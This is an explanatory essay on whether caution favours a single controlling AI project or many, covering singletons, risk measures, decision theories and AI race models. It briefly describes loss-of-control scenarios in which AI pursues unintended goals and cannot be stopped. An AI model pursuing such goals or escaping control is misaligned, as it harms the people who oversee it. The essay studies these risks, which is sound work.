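# Does Risk Aversion Favor a Single Controlling AI Project?

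## What it means to choose between one AI project and many

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, may follow soon afterwards. People who work on AI governance disagree about how many organizations should control such systems. Some would give control of the most advanced AI to one project under a government or a group of governments. Others would leave it with many independent companies and countries.

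A risk-averse person prefers a safer prospect to a riskier one, even when the riskier one has an equal or somewhat higher expected value (the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes). For example, a risk-averse person might take 50 dollars for certain over a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. With AI nobody knows the odds, and cautious people disagree, with those who favor one project and those who favor many both appealing to caution.

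### Two arguments from caution

A controller is a person, group or institution whose values steer advanced AI and, through it, the future. Nobody knows beforehand how a controller would use nearly unlimited power. People who favor broad control, in which many independent controllers share power over AI, start from this uncertainty.

Suppose half of all possible controllers would make a future worth 100, and the other half a future worth 40. A single controller is equally likely to produce either, so the expected value is 70. Now divide the future equally among a hundred controllers, each drawn independently from the same pool. The expected value is still 70, but the total falls between 64 and 76 about 96% of the time. A risk-averse person would therefore choose a hundred controllers over one. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition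 to advanced AI, contains a similar model in which adding powerholders past a certain number reduces variance without changing the expected value.

A lone controller might also be worse than a person picked at random. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that when one organization holds ultimate power, people compete fiercely to run it, and the ruthless often win. But who won would matter much less, and even a dictator might do well, if nearly anyone, given time and superintelligent advice, came to hold the same correct values and acted on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill judge such convergence unlikely in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), though a few writers hold that secure power would itself improve the person who had it.

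The hundred controllers in the example do not interact, but real holders of powerful AI would compete, and the case for a single project starts from that competition. In a multipolar world, where several independent actors hold advanced AI of comparable strength, each has a reason to race, meaning to develop AI faster than it would if no rival could get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races. A rival may win anyway, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI.

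If there is a 20% chance that rivalry among the hundred ends in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the future's value, which counts as 0, their average falls to 56. Their worst outcome becomes 0, against 40 for the single controller, and many cautious people would then prefer the single controller. But a single project can also lose control of its AI, and a tyrant might make a future worth far less than 40, so the example doesn't settle which is better. The case for broad control depends on the controllers leaving one another's shares mostly intact. A single project has to remove the rivalry to be safer in this way, and whether it would depends on what kind of single project its supporters have in mind.

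### Bostrom's singleton

The most general version of "one" is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

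A world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, is the obvious case. Bostrom's definition also covers a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Some arrangements without a ruler qualify too. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same goals, they would together count as one agency in his broad sense. So would a world in which everybody followed a single moral code that told its followers to favor each other, provided the code was detailed enough to produce coordinated action. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

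A singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could make its decisions. A superintelligent singleton might go almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving daily life alone.

All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off because nobody can enforce an agreement among them. Bostrom's first example is an arms race. Each state arms because the other might, both bear the cost, and the weapons may eventually go off. His second is a race to colonize space that burns up the resources everyone was racing for, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts will happen without a singleton. Third, one state or small group might use a technological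 breakthrough to harm everybody else or grab enormous resources. That group might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom thinks one formed beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly. The last example is evolutionary. Competition favors the traits that spread best, whether or not they are worth having, and a singleton could change which traits are favored.

None of this makes a singleton desirable in itself. Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", since the term describes how many agencies are at the top, not what they want. A good singleton would solve the problems above, but a bad one would ruin the whole civilization because, in his words, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state goes wrong today, its competitors may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run neighbors. These corrections would not work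 under a bad singleton. Bostrom also listed extra bureaucracy and the danger of creating a singleton by force against strong opponents as drawbacks, but noted that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

Of the two arguments from caution, the one about a moral bet concerns whose values shape the future, and the one about rivalry concerns how many powers have no authority above them. A democratic world republic could draw on the values of billions of people and would still be the only such power.

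### One project is not yet a singleton

Much of the public debate concerns something smaller than a singleton. A single project is one organization that develops the most advanced AI within a country, an alliance or the world. The arrangements differ mainly in the rivals they leave standing:

| Arrangement | Who develops the most advanced AI | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar world | Several companies or states of comparable strength | Each is a rival to the others |
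| One project in one country | One organization, public or private | Projects in other countries |
| One project for an alliance | A body that several governments share | Countries outside the alliance |
| One project for the world | A body that all the leading powers share | No rival project if nobody cheats, but member states keep their armies |
| Singleton | The agency at the top, or whoever it permits | None |

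A national project is the version with the most prominent official backing in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Such a project could end the race among American companies but would leave China as a competitor, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the possibility that China would speed up in response. So "one project" can mean less racing within a country but more racing between countries.

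Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons why an AI project run by an alliance of governments would be harder to challenge than one run by a single government. The alliance would have more military and economic strength, it could include every country that the supply of advanced chips depends on, and it would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. A worldwide project would extend membership furthest, but it would be a singleton only if no state could leave and start its own project.

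One country could lead in AI while power within it stays spread over several companies. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, treats this as a different plan from a lead by one body. Another option is a common rule that limits the speed or risk of AI development for every developer. It is meant to provide the coordination people want from a single project while keeping developers separate. A rule on AI alone would still be much narrower than a singleton, which has final authority over everything important.

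### How a lead could become domination

A national project might nonetheless become a singleton without anyone planning it. This could happen if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

AI might produce such a lead because AI can do AI research. Better systems design still better systems, which do the next round of research faster, in a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a mathematical point about economic growth that also applies here. When the growth rate keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same growth path.

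Suppose one AI project is three months behind another. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader stays about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), the leader is still about 1.2 times as capable after a year, but twice as capable after 21 months and nearly five times as capable a little over two months later. Real progress would hit limits at some point, but the gap could become decisive before then.

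If it did not, the leader might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence, according to Forethought's note on world government. The note acknowledges that this is speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress goes, how long the fast phase lasts, and how far the leading project can manage without outside suppliers. Secrecy matters too. According to *Paths to singleton*, a developer that sells its advances or cannot keep them from leaking lets competitors catch up, while one that keeps its gains for its own next round of research may pull away.

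Skeptics doubt that one AI project could gain a lasting advantage over the rest of the world. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even if it became a thousand times more productive, he argued, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He made an exception for a sudden, unexpected change in which resources matter. If AI research abruptly became the most important resource, a company could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures to protect nuclear forces could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

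Other governments could also act first by threatening war, or withholding parts needed for chipmaking, until the leader gave them a copy of its AI. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to dominate the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. These checks are risky, though, because a state that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike can make states quick to shoot in a crisis, even when the fear is mistaken.

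The choice between one project and many is complicated because a multipolar world may not stay multipolar. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, which might then last forever. Choosing many projects today could therefore lead to a race whose winner rules alone.

### What a judgment has to weigh

The dispute involves four dangers. The first is loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that no human controller intended and nobody can stop them. The second is war, which AI could cause by upsetting the balance of power or by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The third is the erosion of safety as hurried developers skip precautions. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a slower erosion, in which competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI until society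 gradually leaves human control, even though each system does as its user intends. The fourth is tyranny, which becomes easier because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, a dictator with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy no longer needs human supporters who might desert.

A lone project can be careless, and a multipolar world can contain several tyrannies at once, so the four dangers don't divide neatly into tyranny under one project and the other three under many. Each additional controller also raises the chance that one of them is the rare person who wants to destroy everything. Forethought includes that case in its work on moral diversity but considers it rather unlikely that anyone could destroy everything alone.

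We have to decide what "riskier" means before any of these dangers can count for or against an option. In the made-up example with the 20% chance of catastrophe, the hundred controllers had a lower average outcome and a worse worst case than the single controller. But the variance of their outcomes (the average squared distance from the expected value) is about 790, against 900 for the single controller, so by that measure the hundred controllers are the safer option despite their chance of extinction.

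Once a measure is chosen, the next step is to estimate the harm from rivalry, including how much racing raises the chance of losing control, how far competition erodes safety and human influence, and how likely several AI powers are to fight. The step after that is to estimate what a single controller might do and how much difference each additional controller would make. The actual proposals need a separate test, because a plan for one national project may leave in place the foreign rival that its supporters cite as the reason for it. A numerical comparison is worth doing only after these steps.

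## Choose a measure of risk before comparing

The hundred rival controllers ranked above the single one on variance because variance ignores how good the average outcome is. Certain extinction and a guaranteed perfect future both have a variance of 0, since in each case every possible outcome has the same value. A person who wanted only the lowest variance would be indifferent between them.

### What variance measures when extinction is possible

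Whether humanity will survive the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain, and so is how good the future will be if it does. Let s be the chance of survival. Suppose the value of the future after survival has mean m and variance v, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of the future is then s·m.

The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. After survival the average square is v + m², and a catastrophe adds nothing, so the overall average square is s(v + m²). Subtracting the square of the expected value, s²m², leaves

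variance = s·v + s(1−s)·m²

We can call s·v the rule term, because it comes from not knowing how the survivors' rulers will behave, and s(1−s)·m² the survival term, because it comes from not knowing whether anyone will survive.

In the earlier example, m is 70 and v is 900 under a single controller. If a hundred independent controllers each take an equal share, v falls to 900/100, or 9. With an 80% chance of survival (s), the rule term is then 7.2 and the survival term is 784. A million controllers would bring the rule term close to 0 but leave the survival term at 784. If more controllers also mean more rivalry, s falls and the survival term usually grows.

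It doesn't grow forever, though. Here is the same group of a hundred at different levels of danger:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 9 |
| 20% | 56 | 791 |
| 50% | 35 | 1,230 |
| 80% | 14 | 786 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the single controller's variance at 900, someone minimizing variance would choose the hundred at a 20% chance of catastrophe, the single controller at 50%, and the hundred again at 80%. No sensible form of caution would switch back and forth like this as the risk of catastrophe rises. The survival term also contains m², so it increases as the future after survival gets better.

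Even the fall in the rule term depends on the controllers being independent. If the values of any two controllers' futures have a correlation of ρ, the average across n controllers has a variance of ρ·v + (1−ρ)·v/n. With a correlation of 0.5 and v = 900, a hundred controllers have a variance of about 455, and adding more cannot bring it below 450. Forethought's models of moral diversity assume that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people, but Forethought concedes that people who seize power together would probably be more alike.

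### Concave utility

Economists usually describe caution with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. The function is concave if each extra unit of value adds less utility than the unit before. With a square-root function, a future worth 25 has a utility of 5 and a future worth 100 has a utility of 10. A coin toss between 0 and 100 then has an average utility of 5, so a person with this function would prefer any guaranteed future worth more than 25 to the toss.

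*Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) defines when one uncertain prospect is riskier than another with the same average. A mean-preserving spread takes some probability from the middle of the distribution and moves it towards both ends, leaving the average unchanged. The paper proves that a prospect can be reached from another by such spreads exactly when it equals the other plus random noise that averages zero, and exactly when everyone with a concave utility function likes it no better. Higher variance is a weaker condition, because a spread always raises the variance, but a prospect can have a higher variance without being a spread of the other.

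For example, suppose one plan has a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise produces a future worth 60. Another has no chance of extinction and produces 47 with 90% probability and 117 with 10% probability. Both average 54. The plan that risks extinction has the lower variance, 324 against 441, but a person with square-root utility prefers the other, which has an expected utility of 7.25 against 6.97. A risk-averse person who saw no extra value in any future above 60 would choose the plan that risks extinction. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that when two prospects have equal averages and neither is a spread of the other, some risk-averse people will prefer the first and some the second.

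Their result supports broad control as long as rivalry does no harm. The outcome under one controller is the average of the hundred outcomes plus noise, so everyone with a concave utility function should prefer the hundred, however cautious they are. If rivalry does harm, it lowers the expected value under the hundred. The result then no longer applies, because it compares only prospects with equal expected values, and the choice depends on how cautious a person is.

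A concave function also implies that each additional unit of a good adds less value than the last, which some cautious people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both the same concave function. Likewise, under this theory, someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing lives are exactly twice as good cannot be risk-averse about the number of such lives.

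The economist Matthew Rabin found another difficulty. If people maximize expected utility, mild caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. For example, someone who would turn down a coin toss to lose 100 dollars or win 110, whatever their wealth, must also turn down a coin toss to lose 1,000 dollars or win any sum at all.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argued that knowing how much we value each outcome and how likely it is doesn't settle what to do. We must also decide how much to favor a sure, fairly good outcome over a chance at an extraordinary one. Expected utility theorists hold that every rational person chooses the option with the highest average value, while Buchak allows rational people to differ on this.

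The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and counts it in full. It then adds each improvement over that outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, u₁ the worst and u₃ the best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the result is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂)

The person's risk function, r, rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) uses as its illustration, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is risk-averse.

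Suppose a single controller has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise makes a future worth 40 or 100 with equal odds. The 90% chance of getting at least 40 has a weight of 0.81, and the 45% chance of getting the further 60 has a weight of 0.2025. The risk-weighted value is 0.81 × 40 + 0.2025 × 60, or about 45, while the expected value is 63.

The theory can explain choices that expected utility theory can't. Most people would rather have a 10% chance of 5 million dollars than an 11% chance of 1 million. But most would also take 1 million for certain over an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no utility function alone can produce both preferences, but one combined with a risk function like p² can.

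Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory can make a plan and then want to abandon it partway through, or turn down free information. Followers of the theory also violate the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Someone who finds these objections decisive can still be cautious through concave utility, but then has to accept that extra value matters less the more value there already is.

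### Worst-case reasoning

Some people think nobody has any idea of the odds and want to plan for the worst. The strictest way to do this is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Maximin is little use here because both a single project and a multipolar world could end in extinction, so they tie with a worst outcome of 0. If only one of them could also lead to a future worse than extinction, maximin would reject that option even if the chance were one in a trillion.

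A more useful version is for people who can put the odds within a range. They find each option's lowest expected value across that range and choose the option for which it is highest. A less pessimistic person can average this lowest value with the expected value from a best estimate of the odds, giving the best estimate more weight the more they trust it.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: caution about bad outcomes, caution about unreliable odds, and a donor's dislike of the chance of making no difference. The third matters for deciding where to give money, but it doesn't affect whether one AI project is safer than many.

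### An unpredictable ruler

Suppose a single controller has a 10% chance of catastrophe. If humanity survives, the controller is equally likely to make the best possible future, worth 1, or a worthless one, worth 0. Many controllers would reliably make a future worth 0.5 if they didn't destroy themselves first.

The single controller's expected value is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The many's is 0.5 times their chance of survival, which is higher as long as their chance of catastrophe stays below 10%. With square-root utility, the single controller's expected utility is still 0.45, since the square root of 1 is 1, but the many's is about 0.71 times their chance of survival. A person with this utility would prefer the many as long as their chance of catastrophe stays below about 36%.

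Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives the single controller a score of 0.45², or about 0.20, and gives the many 0.5 times the square of their survival chance. The limit is again about 36%. When a gamble has only one outcome above 0, its risk-weighted score is the square of its square-root score. The two rules therefore always rank such gambles the same way, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

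Risk-averse people accept such a high chance of catastrophe from many projects because a single controlling project already has a 55% chance of producing nothing of value. A person who only minimized variance would choose many projects at any chance of catastrophe, even 100%.

The limit falls sharply if the bad ruler isn't so bad. Let the single controller's worse future be worth 0.4 instead of 0, and let the many make 0.7, which is still the average. The highest chance of catastrophe that each chooser would accept from the many changes as follows:

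| How the chooser decides | Bad ruler makes 0 | Bad ruler makes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root utility | 36% | 12% |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 36% | 20% |

So if the bad ruler would be tolerable, caution raises the danger people should accept for the sake of broad control by only 2 to 10 percentage points. The kind of caution also matters in this case, because the two rules now give different answers.

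### A predictable project

Now suppose a single project would give a 90% chance of survival and reliably produce a mediocre future, worth 0.5. Having many projects would give only a 60% chance of survival but produce a better future, worth 0.8.

| | One project | Many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Square-root utility | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 0.41 | 0.29 |

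Someone who maximizes expected value should choose many projects, while both kinds of risk-averse person should choose the single project. Expected value favors many projects up to a 44% chance of catastrophe, but the risk-averse rules favor them only up to 29%. Risk aversion had the opposite effect in the gamble on an unpredictable ruler, where it made people more willing to accept rivalry.

Almost all the uncertainty about the single project is now about survival. If the project instead produced 1 or 0 with equal odds, its average after survival would still be 0.5, but its square-root score would fall to 0.45 and its risk-weighted score to 0.20. Both are below the scores of the many projects, so cautious people would then prefer them to the single project.

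If the project reliably produced a future worth less than about 0.36, both kinds of risk-averse person would still choose the many projects, despite their 40% chance of catastrophe. Risk aversion therefore favors a single project only if its rule is predictable and tolerable. Anyone who argues for a single project from caution has to show both that it would be more likely to survive and that people can know roughly how it will use its power.

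The comparison changes again if the survival figures are unreliable. Suppose the chance of survival could be anywhere from 70% to 95% with a single project and from 30% to 80% with many. The lowest expected values are then 0.35 and 0.24, so a person who plans for the worst odds should choose the single project. Someone who takes a weighted average of these values and the best estimates, 0.45 and 0.48, would choose many projects only if the best estimates got more than about 79% of the weight. These results depend on the range being wider for many projects, and a critic of centralized power might well assume the opposite.

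Caution also changes how much a better future is worth compared with a safer one. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving times the value if we survive. In one of its illustrations, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the 20% risk of not surviving. For a person with square-root utility, or with r(p) = p², the 10% would have to rise to 15.6%. A risk-averse person should therefore require a larger improvement in the future before giving up some safety, but if the expected future is this poor, they will still often find that improving it matters more than improving the odds of survival.

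### Whether tyranny can be worse than extinction

All these comparisons treat extinction as the worst outcome. But a tyranny that kept billions of people in misery for a very long time might be worse than extinction, and would then have a value below 0. If so, risk aversion can favor an option with a lower chance of survival.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, worked through a model with four possible futures. The unit is one year of human life at an extremely high level of happiness:

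| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, a small oligarchy might have enslaved almost everyone. Pettigrew compared a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. In both cases, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. The first charity increases the expected value by about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one and so gains a hundred times as much probability.

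With Buchak's rule and a risk function of pᵏ, where k is greater than 1.5, the order reverses. The charity that hastens extinction comes first, doing nothing comes second, and preventing extinction comes last. The weights at k = 1.5 show why. The happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but its weight is that number to the power of 1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million, but its weight is higher, at about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although the happy one is a hundred times as likely.

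This isn't extreme caution. A person with a risk function close to p¹·⁵ would take 35 units for certain over a coin toss for 100 or nothing, while someone with r(p) = p² would settle for just over 25.

Pettigrew did not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He said many readers would take the result as a reason to reject the assumptions about value or morality behind it, and he remained agnostic. The result also depends on how bad the worst future is. If the miserable future were a third as bad as the happy one is good, a person with k = 1.5 would switch to the charity that prevents extinction, but a person with k = 1.6 would not.

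The same reasoning applies to the predictable single project. Give it a small chance, if humanity survives, of becoming a tyranny worth −1, as bad as the best future is good. Leave the many as they were, with no such chance. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the single project becomes worse than the many once the chance of tyranny passes about 4.6%. At about 17% it becomes worse than certain extinction, whereas someone who goes by expected value wouldn't say so until 33%. A fair comparison would also include some chance of tyranny among the many, but small differences in this chance can outweigh a large difference in survival. (Negative numbers have no real square root, so a person who relies on concave utility would need a different function here.)

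### Whose caution should count

Anyone who chooses between one AI project and many is also choosing for other people, who have different attitudes to risk. Buchak proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the person was that cautious would rule out a gamble. He would instead consider everyone's attitude and give extra weight to the more cautious people.

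Pettigrew gives the example of a climber who leads a roped group of eight up a mountain and can't consult the others before a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down, even though the majority would go on. But he doesn't give cautious people a veto, so a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people are too cautious to want them.

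Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the climbing case more simply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. On their account, the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general.

They raise a further problem, which is that future people's attitudes to risk may depend on what we choose. In one of their cases, a parent could have a child now who has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. Or the parent could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favors having had the other. A single AI project and a multipolar world would probably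 also produce people with different attitudes to risk, so counting future people's attitudes may not settle the choice between them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the argument that caution favors extinction. If a miserable future is the main worry, they argue, it is better to work directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a mediocre or happy one is better than shifting it to extinction. Trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely, since people would not all agree to stop having children, and other methods, such as engineered weapons, could leave survivors in a much worse world.

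The argument against hastening extinction also applies to the choice between one project and many. A cautious person who fears tyranny under a single project doesn't have to accept a high chance of catastrophe to avoid tyranny if there are ways to make it less likely within the project. For example, limits on the leaders' power could replace some of the chance of misery with a chance of tolerable government. This would be better by expected value and by every risk-averse rule here, provided the limits don't make survival less likely.

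## Estimate how much racing raises the chance of losing control of AI

The examples so far assumed a chance of catastrophe from rivalry, such as 20% or 40%, without justifying it. No race to superintelligence has finished, so the chance can't be estimated from past cases. Economists and philosophers have instead built mathematical models of such races. These models show why rivals would take risks that none would take alone, and which assumptions make the danger large or small. Their percentages are no more reliable than the figures put into them.

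### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

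A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but its precautions depend on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up must choose s − Δ to overtake it. The runner-up would then get s − Δ, the probability that its AI works, instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/e to prevent it. With an enmity e of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of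 disaster is 70%.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level, μ/(en) for n teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger affects the team's decision only if it wins, which has probability 1/n, so each team expects to lose less by cutting safety when there are more teams.

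Here are the chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' positions have neither reason to be less careful.

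Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it makes a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut precautions, so it chooses full safety and never causes a disaster. A real project without rivals could still misjudge the danger, or hurry because a president wanted results before an election. Because the model leaves out every source of danger except rivalry, it favors a single project by assumption and can't be used to estimate how safe one would be.

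### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes doom less likely, but it delays the firm and so lowers its chance of reaching AGI first.

If an industry with fixed total resources splits into more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

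Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the danger is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

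The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make doom less likely when there are few firms, because they have room to spend on safety as well as speed, but it makes doom more likely in a crowded market. Limiting access to computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom in an industry that has already consolidated.

But the risk doesn't depend only on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, adding a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could improve outcomes, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

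### What a month of delay has to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the chance of losing control of AI. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

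Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger from every later, stronger system. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous system.

Gan measures danger by hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a chance of about 11%, and 1.39 means 75%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hoped to gain. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

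A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N−1)π

The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | How much less a lab values a payoff for each month it has to wait | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How much a head start helps: a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 a month |
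| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

At this value of κ, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The rule comes from comparing what a lab gains by finishing a month earlier with the hazard it adds. The lab gains r because it gets its payoff sooner, and κ(N−1)π/N because its odds of winning the prize improve. Its own AI accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so hurrying adds one Nth of what the whole industry would add by speeding up together. Setting the lab's gain equal to the hazard it adds and multiplying by N gives the rule.

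With three labs, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N−1)π is 7.5%, so a month of delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule all the labs slow down together. None of them loses ground, and the danger falls at every lab. The industry would then accept a month that lowered the cumulative hazard by only r, or 0.25 points. This is how the differences play out:

| Who sets the pace | Required cut in hazard per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
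|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 10.6% or 12.5% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Spending 0.06% on capability is more than it sounds, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and so grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months.

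When N is 1, the term κ(N−1)π disappears and Nr becomes r. A lab with no rivals therefore has the same requirement as an industry under a common rule, so it chooses the same pace and has the same 6% chance of catastrophe. In this model, three separate labs that all obey a speed limit are as safe as a single project. The extra danger comes from the lack of coordination, and merging the labs is only one way to coordinate them.

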